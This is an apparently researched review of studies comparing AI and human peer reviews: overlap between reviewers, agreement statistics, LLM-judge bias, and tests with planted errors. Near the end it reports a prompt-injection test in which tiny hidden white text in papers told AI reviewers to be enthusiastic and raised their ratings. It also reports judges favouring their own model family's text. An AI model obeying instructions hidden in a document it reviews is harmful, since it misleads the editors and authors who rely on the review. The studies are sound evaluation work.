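Long comments on evidence can also obscure a reasonable point. In its review of the MRI paper, GPT-5.2 questioned whether a small, short study could establish that the scanner is safe. The expert complained that the review had six paragraphs on biological effects, although the paper was about imaging methods.

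### Overlap between reviewers

Kim and colleagues also compared each item with every item from the other reviewers of the same paper. Including pairs within a single review, there were 65,704 pairs. Two items count as similar if they make the same criticism of the same part of the paper, even with different evidence. If one reviewer objects that Figure 2 has no error bars and another dislikes its colours, the items are not similar because the criticisms differ.

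GPT-5.4 classified the pairs. In a test on 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 87.1 percent of the similar pairs but also called 3.2 percent of the different ones similar. If π is the true share of similar pairs, GPT-5.4 should therefore report a share of

p = 0.871π + 0.032(1 − π)

For pairs from two human reviewers, it reported 6.0 percent. Solving for π gives (0.060 − 0.032) / 0.839, or about 3.3 percent. Kim and colleagues report these corrected estimates:

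| Reviewers compared | Similar pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The AI reviewers clearly overlap more, but the sixfold difference is partly due to their shorter reviews. If two reviewers each list four criticisms and share one, 1 of the 16 possible pairs matches, or about 6 percent. If they each list nine and share one, 1 of 81 pairs matches, or about 1 percent.

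Multiplying the share of similar pairs by the average number of items in a review roughly corrects for review length. An AI item has about 0.209 × 4.2 = 0.9 matches in another model's review, and a human item has about 0.034 × 8.8 = 0.3 matches in another human's. By this estimate, models' reviews overlap about three times as much as humans' do.

In the study's main example of overlap, the reviewed paper claims that its method for simulating molecules needs a thousandth of the training data that a rival does. It compares a model trained on 133 examples with one trained on 133,500. Claude and Gemini objected that the authors never tested the two methods on the same amount of data. GPT-5.2 criticised the same comparison, saying the training and test data were too alike. Kim and colleagues call the three concerns identical, although under their own definition GPT-5.2's could count as a different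 criticism of the same target.

The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a similar pattern in machine learning. It compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and reported a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much within and across papers.

Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is different from replacing the panel with AI reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised about 27 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, while another human raised 26 percent. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83 percent of the parts of a paper that a human criticised, but raised only 46 percent of the human's criticisms.

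The models also raised items that no human reviewer had. These new items made up 26 percent of the models' total, and 82 percent of them were correct. They were as well evidenced as the rest but slightly less likely to be highly significant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) likewise suggests that AI and human reviewers complement each other, with AI systems listing many technical issues and humans concentrating on higher-level concerns.

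### How far the experts agreed

Two scientists independently graded 908 items from 27 papers. They had no training session beforehand. The table gives three measures of their agreement:

| Question | Items | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

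Kappa and AC1 have the same formula, (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how Pₑ is calculated.

For the evidence rating, the reported figures are consistent with two experts who each answer "sufficient" about 92.6 percent of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.926² + 0.074² = 86.3 percent of items. Their actual agreement of 88 percent is barely higher, so kappa is (0.880 − 0.863) / (1 − 0.863), or about 0.12.

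Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear when one answer makes up more than about 60 percent of cases. Under AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.926 × 0.074, or 13.7 percent, which gives a score of 0.86.

Kim and colleagues call that score "almost perfect", using a scale designed for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using that scale for AC1.

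The low kappa reflects that the experts hardly agreed on which items lacked sufficient evidence, though they agreed that most items had enough. In this reconstruction, each expert would call the evidence insufficient for about seven out of 100 items, but both would do so for only one or two. GPT-5.2's 5-point lead over the top-rated human on evidence is therefore better read as rough equality than as a clear win.

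The experts agreed more often about evidence in AI reviews (94.3 percent) than in human ones (83.9 percent), perhaps because the AI items presented their evidence in a fixed format.

Disagreement over significance matters more for the overall result, because GPT-5.2's lead in the share of items that passed all three tests depends mainly on that judgement. The experts chose the same level of significance for only 60 percent of items.

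## Do the newest models still trail human reviewers on these dimensions?

In most studies that compare whole reviews, strong models from mid-2025 onwards match or beat human reviewers on evidence, thoroughness and constructive advice. The results for correctness conflict, and people who know a paper well often complain that AI reviews dwell on minor points. The size of a model's lead also depends a good deal on who grades the reviews.

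### Three models graded by GPT-5

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues compared human reviews with reviews by GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout. They used 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, in the versions the human reviewers saw. The models could not search the web and received at most five of each paper's figures. They had instructions to cite evidence, such as a section title or table number.

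GPT-5 was also the judge. It read the full paper with one review at a time and gave 1 to 5 points on each of five dimensions. For evidence support, it had to check that objective arguments were correct and based on the paper's content, and that subjective ones came with reasons. These are the averages for the ICLR papers:

| Dimension | GPT-5 | Qwen3 | Llama 4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
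| Coverage | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Evidence support | 5.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Constructiveness | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Conciseness | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-5 graded its own reviews, so its scores should be read with caution. Its four averages of 5.0 also have a standard deviation of 0.0, so practically every GPT-5 review got full marks and the scale could not separate better reviews from worse ones.

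Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3 comes from a different company and still scored far above humans on evidence. The judge also put Llama 4 slightly below humans, so it did not favour all AI text. Its scores fit a simple count of references to figures, tables, sections and equations, which GPT-5 made much more often than human reviewers did and Llama 4 made rarely.

Human reviewers averaged 3.5 for evidence on the *Nature Communications* papers, a full point higher than at ICLR, while GPT-5 again scored 5.0. Journal reviewers may be more careful, but this sample contains only papers that the journal accepted.

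### What the longer reviews add

GPT-5's reviews of the ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, although the prompt gave 2,000 as the usual maximum. Human reviews averaged 454. The judge took off only one point for conciseness, which seems generous for reviews more than seven times as long as human ones.

A longer review is more likely to mention something a human reviewer noticed. Fichtl and colleagues extracted a median of 36 separate concerns per GPT-5 review and 11 per human review. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52 percent of the weaknesses that the human reviewers listed, while a single human covered 27 percent of those listed by the others. For *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33 and 14 percent.

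To correct for length, the researchers cut each review to the number of weaknesses one human reviewer typically raised for that paper, then averaged coverage over all possible selections of that size. Suppose a model lists 30 weaknesses, a typical human lists 10, and each human concern the model covers matches only one of the model's points. A random selection of 10 keeps any given match a third of the time, so coverage of 48 percent falls to 16 percent on average.

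With this correction, GPT-5's criticisms matched human concerns about as often as another human reviewer's did, and the other two models were close. But the correction selects points at random, and a reviewer limited to ten points would presumably choose the most important ones, so the result doesn't show how good a short GPT-5 review would be.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 would favor the more important concerns. Of the concerns human reviewers raised, it covered 46 percent of those classed as essential, 34 percent of those classed as recommended and 12 percent of those classed as minor. Llama 4 covered only 22 percent of the essential concerns, and Qwen3 only 26 percent.

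Fichtl and colleagues also measured *granularity*, which is how detailed or general a text is, with lower scores meaning finer detail. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 60.7, human reviews 68.4, and Qwen3's and Llama 4's about 70. Qwen3's result casts some doubt on the LLM judge's score of 4.9 out of 5 for its understanding, a dimension that includes making detailed comments specific to the paper.

The models did worst at rating the papers. Human reviewers gave the ICLR submissions an average rating of 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and Qwen3 and Llama 4 both averaged 7.9. The prompt gave the models a 10-point scale with slightly different steps from ICLR's, but that can hardly explain gaps this large.

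| Reviewer | Correlation with average human rating | Accepted papers rated higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Qwen3 wrote reviews that the judge considered excellent, but its ratings were almost useless for telling which papers were better. Calibration may fix much of the problem with ratings. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, reports that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, calibrated on ICLR 2025 reviews, agrees with a human's score about as well as two humans agree with each other.

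### Claude Opus 4.8 against paid experts

Most comparisons use reviews written by busy volunteers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses stronger human reviews. They come from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a paper before its authors submit it to a journal. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

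The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice:

- **Matched:** with rapidPeer's own reviewer guidelines and no tools
- **Tuned:** with a prompt written for the model and access to web search, which it used 12.4 times per review on average

The judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company. It first decided which of seven areas applied to each paper: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It then compared the two reviews overall and in each area, and scored each from 0 to 10. Because LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first, GPT-5.5 made every comparison in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times.

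| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 compares the two reviews | AI review preferred in 132 of 134 pairs, 2 undecided |
| GPT-5.5 also reads the paper | AI review preferred in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Three former journal editors compare reviews | AI review preferred in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Share of claims that the paper contradicts | 5.5% for AI, 15.9% for humans |

(As EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out, one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins instead of 132.)

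King and Worthington report on their project page that the AI reviews came out ahead in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, overall and in every area. The low end matches the editors' 26 out of 30. The AI reviews also had higher average scores in all seven areas.

The editors' result is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 30 judgements. Even if these were all independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 95 percent, which is still a clear preference for the AI reviews.

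The count of incorrect claims is more informative about evidence because each review's claims were checked against the paper. The count covers the matched reviews, which Claude wrote without tools. EconoTimes reports 57 errors in 1,039 assessments for the AI reviews and 152 in 956 for the human ones. That is about eight assessments per AI review and seven per human review, so Claude's lower error rate does not come from making fewer claims.

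Unverifiable claims stayed in the totals but did not count as errors, which would help whichever side made more of them. The definition of an error is also narrower than in the study by Kim and colleagues, where poor judgement alone could make a criticism incorrect.

### Objections to the Harvard study

Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to both the LLM judges and the editors. An LLM judge may prefer AI reviews because models reason similarly. The editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they could not properly assess a review's scientific depth.

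King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. In one check, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and in another they compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both checks. The AI reviews also cited no fabricated sources.

Rewriting the reviews removes any preference GPT-5.5 has for AI prose, but GPT-5.5 may still rate Claude's list of problems higher if the two models tend to find the same ones. The editors' judgements help here because the editors are human, but they didn't have the papers, so they could mostly assess how convincing each review sounded.

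Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an LLM generated the dimensions for comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz still credits the study with a wide range of robustness checks and accepts that LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers.

The second point matters because, if an LLM chose the dimensions, it could have left out something that human reviewers do well. However, Dolan describes the seven areas as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas, and they include theory and framing, where one might expect human experts to do best. The tuned prompt did not contain the judging rubric.

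Heng Li's main concern is that authors have to answer every comment in an ordinary journal review, and Li has seen an AI review with more than 30 bullet points. No study has yet tested AI reviews where authors have to answer every comment. King and Worthington did not measure whether revisions improved the papers, and they say further evidence is needed for papers outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose a conflict of interest because they helped create and run the service.

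### What authors and reviewers preferred at AAAI-26

The largest survey of people who had read the papers comes from the AAAI-26 conference, which ran its own AI reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

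The AI review was clearly labeled, gave no rating and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review, answering on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives the AI reviews' five largest leads and the three criteria on which human reviews did better.

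| Criterion | Lead of AI reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

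AI reviews thus scored higher than human reviews for finding errors but lower for their own accuracy, which can happen when a reviewer checks many details.

These averages partly compare different groups, because authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. Authors whose papers did badly may also mark down the human reviewers for their low ratings, whereas the AI reviewer gave no ratings. The differences were indeed larger among authors than among committee members. But authors whose papers were accepted also considered the AI reviews more thorough, so resentment can't explain the whole preference.

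Among reviewers and committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said the review had changed their view of the paper.

The most common complaint in the written comments was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. The other four in the top five were nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow grasp of the research field. Some of the nitpicking may come from appendices. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), a study of papers from ICLR and three language-technology conferences, urges reviewers to weigh criticism based on appendices appropriately.

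A separate test supports the complaint about the big picture. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's conference, then compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of flaw | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
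| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Flaws in significance were the hardest to find with either method. The stage that looked specifically for them found 53 percent, but the system left some of those out of the final review. A better search for flaws would not fix these omissions, because they are failures of prioritising.

The system's model dates from 2025. The test included no human reviewers, so it shows where the system was weak but not whether people would have found more.

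### Journal editors and authors

Editors were grading reviews long before LLMs existed, often with the *Review Quality Instrument*, which dates from 1999. Its eight questions, each scored on a five-point scale, cover matters such as the importance and originality of the research, the strengths and weaknesses of its methods, its presentation, the interpretation of its results, and whether the reviewer was constructive and substantiated the comments. The question about substantiation is the closest to evidence-based critique on ReviewBench.

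In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues used this instrument to compare LLM and human reviews of submissions to the medical journal *The BMJ*. Five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5, each reviewed five submissions using a single prompt. An experienced editor graded these 25 reviews and 10 human ones.

| Question | LLMs | Humans |
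|---|---|---|
| Identifies strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructive | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Alahdab and colleagues single out these three differences, and substantiation is not among them. That fits the ReviewBench results, where models of this generation were constructive but rarely gave evidence. Alahdab and colleagues' results are preliminary because they rest on five papers and one editor's opinion. The full study will cover 200 submissions to four journals, and the researchers plan to add a second editor and a survey of the authors.

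King and Worthington cite two other journal studies from 2026 with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and rated the ones by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

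Authors do not always share the preference seen at AAAI-26. Heng Li reports that in a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clearness and politeness. These two correspond to ReviewBench's clarity and tone dimensions.

Heng Li accepts that authors may prefer the review that asks for less work, and that this could affect the results, but argues that a long review that misses the main scientific issues is far worse.

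### What kinds of criticism each side makes

A review can be convincing without raising a paper's most important problem. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) therefore compares the kinds of points that human and LLM reviewers make. It covers 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions, and one review of each submission by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model. A program split the reviews into weaknesses and questions, and Gemma labelled each point.

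They called a weakness *high-order* if it concerned the paper's concepts, contribution, assumptions, limitations or place in the field, as opposed to a fact or a procedure. They also scored how far the reviewer had developed the argument:

- **1:** a bare claim
- **2:** a claim with data
- **3:** a reason that connects the data to the claim
- **4:** wider support for that reason
- **5:** an answer to a possible counterargument

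Suppose a reviewer of SqueezeLLM writes only that the paper's idea is too close to earlier work. That comment raises a high-order weakness but gets an argument score of 1. A reviewer who explains at length why one experiment needs more samples gets a higher argument score for a procedural point.

Humans raised more high-order weaknesses than Gemma (45.1 percent vs. 37.9 percent). Gemma developed its arguments slightly further than humans did (an average of 1.75 vs. 1.58). Both averages are below 2, so most points from either side had little explicit support.

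Questions showed a similar difference. Gemma's more often asked about causes and mechanisms or asked authors to connect several parts of the paper. Human questions more often directed authors towards a specific revision, by about 6 percentage points. By contrast, Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 attached a recommendation to every weakness, while humans did so for 69 percent. The two studies looked at different parts of a review and at very different models.

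For 600 of the papers, Yang and colleagues also tried an "expert" prompt that emphasised the importance of the problem, the theoretical contribution and the match between claims and evidence.

| Measure | Humans | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Argument score (1–5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

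The expert prompt closed less than half of the gap in high-order weaknesses but greatly increased the amount of explicit argument. A rubric that rewards reasoning would therefore show a large improvement, even though the model's choice of problems changed only a little.

When people labelled a sample of 150 weaknesses, Gemma's labels matched theirs moderately on which were high-order (a kappa of 0.54) but poorly on which came with reasons (0.31). Qwen3-32B's labels matched better on both (0.72 and 0.73). Most of the main differences kept the same direction when Qwen3 labelled or wrote the reviews instead. The labels cover only the form of a criticism, so they don't show whether it is true, and results for a model of this size may not apply to Claude Opus 4.8.

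### Results by model, tools and rater

The table arranges the main comparisons roughly from the oldest and weakest models to the newest.

| Study | AI reviewer | Tools | Rater | AI ahead | Humans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alahdab and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-4o and o3 | None | One editor | Strengths and weaknesses, writing, constructiveness | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | None | LLM labels | Explicit argument, connected questions | High-order weaknesses, guidance on revision |
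| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | None | GPT-5 | Evidence and three other dimensions | Conciseness |
| Biswas and colleagues | A leading model of 2025 | Code, web search | Authors and committee members | Finding errors, new points, suggestions, thoroughness | Avoiding errors and minor points |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Files, code, web search | Scientists in the subfield | Significance | Correctness |
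| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | None, or web search | GPT-5.5 and three editors | All seven areas, fewer incorrect claims | – |

The choice of model seems to matter more than access to tools. Llama 4 and GPT-5 received the same papers and instructions, and neither could search the web, yet they scored 2.4 and 5.0 for evidence. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 made a third as many incorrect claims as paid experts. Tools can reveal things that the paper's text does not, such as a bug in the code, but a strong model can support its criticisms from the paper alone.

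The results also depend a good deal on who rates the reviews. The widest margins come from LLM judges and from editors who had not read the papers. Scientists who graded individual criticisms found GPT-5.2's evidence only about as good as the top-rated human's, while GPT-5 gave its own reviews twice the score it gave human ones. The experiments also used different models and papers, so the choice of rater probably doesn't explain all of the difference in results.

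Raters of all kinds tend to praise thoroughness and constructive suggestions, except for the authors in Lemberger and colleagues' study. They disagree about correctness. Committee members, authors and scientists found more mistakes in AI reviews than in good human ones, while the Harvard audit found fewer. The audit tested Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the models in the other two studies and may make fewer mistakes, but the audit's stricter definition of an error could also explain the result. Scientists could settle this by grading Opus 4.8's reviews point by point.

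The studies may disagree about prioritising partly because their systems had different instructions. AAAI-26's system listed weaknesses in detail, and readers complained that it raised minor ones. Kim and colleagues limited GPT-5.2 to five items, and it beat the top-rated human on significance. A limit on length would also deal with most complaints about verbosity. But it would not help a model recognise that a paper's central idea is old, which is closer to what AAAI-26's readers meant by weak big-picture judgement.

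No one seems to have published a comparison between human reviewers and models released since October 2026. Turner had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's own paper, but that is a single review with no human review to compare it with. The newest models with a published comparison are GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which did well against human reviewers in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*.

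## Does a high score show that a review is sound?

A high score shows that a review is sound only if the judge marks correctly and the rubric rewards finding real errors. Neither is certain. LLM judges accept some criticisms that experts reject, and several reviewing systems miss most of the errors that researchers plant in papers.

### ReviewBench's check against experts

To test their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, Li and colleagues asked experts to rate ReviewGrounder's reviews of 120 randomly chosen papers. The experts used the eight general criteria, while the judge used the checklists written for each paper. The two sets of total scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.90, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the reviews, was 0.79.

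With 120 reviews, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Pearson correlation is about 0.85 to 0.93, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that the judge's scores separate ReviewGrounder's better reviews from its worse ones, but not that they rank different systems as experts would.

The correlation would also stay the same if the judge gave every ReviewGrounder review one point more than the experts did. Li and colleagues report an average difference of 0.097, but they don't give the scale next to the result. If they converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1, the difference would be about 1.6 points on ReviewBench's 16-point range.

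Agreement between the judge and the experts is not reported for individual dimensions, and their totals can match even when they disagree widely on those dimensions. For example, if an expert gives a review 0 for evidence and 2 for comparison, and the judge does the reverse, both pairs of scores add up to 2. A gap as wide as the one between GPT-4.1's tone and evidence scores is unlikely to come from marking errors alone, but smaller differences between dimensions are less certain.

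### Self-preference, length and full marks

GPT-OSS-120B wrote the checklists, scored the reviews and carried out every step of ReviewGrounder after the first draft. This is a problem because LLM judges tend to prefer text that they or a related model wrote, a bias called *self-preference*. ReviewGrounder has no access to a paper's checklist, but the same model may emphasize the same points when it writes the checklist and when it revises the review.

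A judge model from another company would help, but Li and colleagues would also need a different model to write the checklists. Otherwise the new judge would still mark the reviews against criteria that GPT-OSS-120B generated.

A longer review can score higher even if the judge has no preference for long texts. It has more chances to cover the key points on a checklist, and irrelevant comments don't lower its score unless they are false.

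Scores can also cluster at the maximum, as GPT-5's did when it graded its own reviews. ReviewGrounder, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B all average 1.9992 out of 2 for tone on ReviewBench, so the tone score can't help rank them.

| Possible problem | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge prefers its own model's text | Use a judge from another company | Models from different companies may share preferences |
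| The judge prefers a certain style | Rewrite all the reviews in one style | The judge may prefer points that sound plausible to a model |
| The judge prefers long reviews | Compare reviews of similar length | The points may still be wrong |
| Most reviews get full marks | Compare reviews in pairs, or use harder criteria | The better review of a pair may still be poor |

King and Worthington made the first three of these checks in their study of Claude Opus 4.8.

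### Judges agree with each other more than with scientists

Kim and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could replace the scientists in their study. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the 908 criticisms that two scientists had already graded. The models could open the reviewed paper's figures and code and search the web. The table shows how often each kind of pair of graders agreed.

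| Pair | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 86% | 60% | 88% |
| A scientist and an LLM judge | 82–88% | 54–65% | 85–93% |
| Two LLM judges | 89–92% | 85–89% | 91–93% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the judges come close to human agreement. On correctness, though, high agreement is easy to reach. Both scientists called 743 of the items correct, both called 36 incorrect, and they disagreed about 129. A program that called every item correct without reading it would therefore agree with a scientist this often, on average:

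(2 × 743 + 129) / (2 × 908) = 88.9%

All three models do worse than that. Claude averages 86.6 percent across the two scientists, and the other two average 82.2 percent.

A more useful test is whether a judge rejects bad criticisms. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 items that both scientists had rejected, and rejected 41 of the 743 that both had accepted. The total of 54 errors may be too low, since the reported agreement rates imply about 97 on the items where the scientists agreed.

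Ten of the 13 wrongly accepted items came from AI reviewers, although AI reviewers wrote only 37 percent of all items. In one, Gemini wrote that a paper was attempting the mathematically impossible task of working out how absolute quantities vary together from data that give only relative shares. This is a real statistical problem, but the paper's method includes a correction for it, and both scientists rejected the criticism. Kim and colleagues suggest that precise technical vocabulary makes the judge more likely to accept such claims.

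GPT-5.4 also rejected the criticism that the wireless health monitor's code contradicted its claimed measurement rate, reasoning that the authors might have used different code in their experiments. Both scientists considered the criticism correct, significant and well evidenced, because the supplied code was the only version anyone could check.

The researchers tested for self-preference by measuring how often each judge agreed with the scientists about reviews from its own model family. The results were mixed. GPT-5.4, for example, agreed with the scientists more often than usual about the correctness of GPT-5.2's items and less often about their significance. But agreement measures accuracy, and bias would show up more clearly in how many of its own family's bad items a judge accepted.

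When judging significance, LLM judges agree with each other at least 85 percent of the time, but with scientists at most 65 percent. A second LLM judge that confirms the first one's ranking may therefore only be repeating a shared preference.

### What PeerReview Bench measures

Kim and colleagues turned their study into an automatic benchmark, *PeerReview Bench*, with 78 of the 82 papers. It scores AI reviewers on two quantities:

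- **Precision (P):** the share of the AI reviewer's items that an LLM judge considers correct, significant and well evidenced
- **Recall (R):** the share of the human items approved on all three counts that the AI reviewer also raised

The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). It measures the quality of the AI reviewer, not of the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of twelve models, 50.9 percent, just ahead of the newer Opus 4.7 with 50.5 percent. Low recall, 38.4 percent, brought Opus 4.5's score down. Its precision was 75.5 percent, so the F1 score doesn't mean that half of its criticisms were wrong.

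Recall is low partly because the benchmark allows only five items per review, while the average paper has ten approved human items. If a review of such a paper has five items and each matches a different human item, its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

Raising the limit to 15 items increased GPT-5.4's F1 from 41.4 to 58.6 percent, while its precision stayed at about 95 percent. A reviewer therefore scores higher by making more of the points that humans made, but a correct point that no human noticed adds nothing to recall.

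The precision figures are also much higher than the scientists' own ratings would suggest:

| Reviewer | Items passed by scientists | Items passed by the LLM judge | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |

The judge passes GPT-5.2's items about 29 percentage points more often than the scientists did, and Gemini's only 3 points more often. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark leaves out four papers and may use newly written reviews. If the scientists' pass rates replaced the precision figures, GPT-5.2's F1 would fall to about 42 percent, slightly below Gemini's 43 percent.

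### The case against automated reviews

The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that conferences should not use today's AI systems to write reviews. It sets two conditions for an acceptable system, neither of which current systems meet: the system must preserve the variety of opinions that human reviewers bring, and authors must not be able to raise its ratings without improving their science.

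To measure variety, the researchers had AI agents review 60 ICLR 2026 papers and calculated the semantic similarity between reviews. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews.

The difference was larger between reviews of different papers, where human reviews averaged 0.47, Claude's 0.55 and GPT-5.1's 0.65. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22 percent of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1 percent.

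Shared wording and layout could explain some of this, but similar summaries aren't the only cause, because the difference within papers grew when the researchers compared only weaknesses and questions. In the reviews that ICLR received, the effect was much smaller (0.486 for reviews that a detector classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest). All the simulated AI reviewers used the same prompt, and more varied prompts might produce more varied reviews.

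The paper also compares how well human and AI ratings predict the conference's decisions. It uses the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher rating than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the average human rating had an AUC of 0.82 and the average AI rating had an AUC of 0.71.

AI ratings contain useful information, but less than human ratings do. Part of the gap may come from averaging, since these papers probably had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more ratings reduces noise. Area chairs also read both kinds of review before deciding, so the ratings influenced the decisions they are supposed to predict.

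In the 60-paper test, the AI ratings correlated at only 0.15 with human ratings but at 0.49 with each other. As with the judges of single criticisms, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

To test whether authors could manipulate the ratings, the researchers had a model rewrite each paper using its source text and first AI review, without new experiments. AI reviewers then rated the papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a 10-point scale across 24 combinations of prompts and models. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly better rating, but many changes only added hedging or emphasis, and some added interpretations the results did not support.

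Hidden instructions can have a larger effect. Teo and colleagues added tiny white text to 50 papers, telling AI reviewers to be enthusiastic. The rating that GPT-4.1 inferred from one system's reviews rose by 2.4 points.

A rubric that scores the review itself offers some protection against undeserved praise, because a review full of it should score worse. When Li and colleagues hid instructions in 500 papers, DeepReviewer-14B's total score on ReviewBench fell from 7.70 to 7.30, while ReviewGrounder's hardly changed.

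### Planting a known error

A more direct way to test a reviewer is to put an error into a paper and check whether the review mentions it. The researchers know what the error is, so nobody has to decide whether the review is good overall. The largest such test described here is the contradiction benchmark by Teo and colleagues, which uses 257 papers from five conferences in machine learning and related fields. They built it in four steps:

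1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns each paper into a network of claims, evidence, methods and experimental details, with links between related points.
2. A program measures each point's distance from the paper's main claims. A main claim has distance 0, a point that directly supports it has distance 1, and so on.
3. For one point at each distance, GPT-4.1 rewrites the passage so that it contradicts the original.
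4. The researchers produce a separate copy of the paper for each contradiction.

Each of the 1,164 altered papers contains one planted error. One original paper says an image model can use its own vision component to defend itself against manipulated images. The altered copy says the component needs retraining or outside help to do this, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

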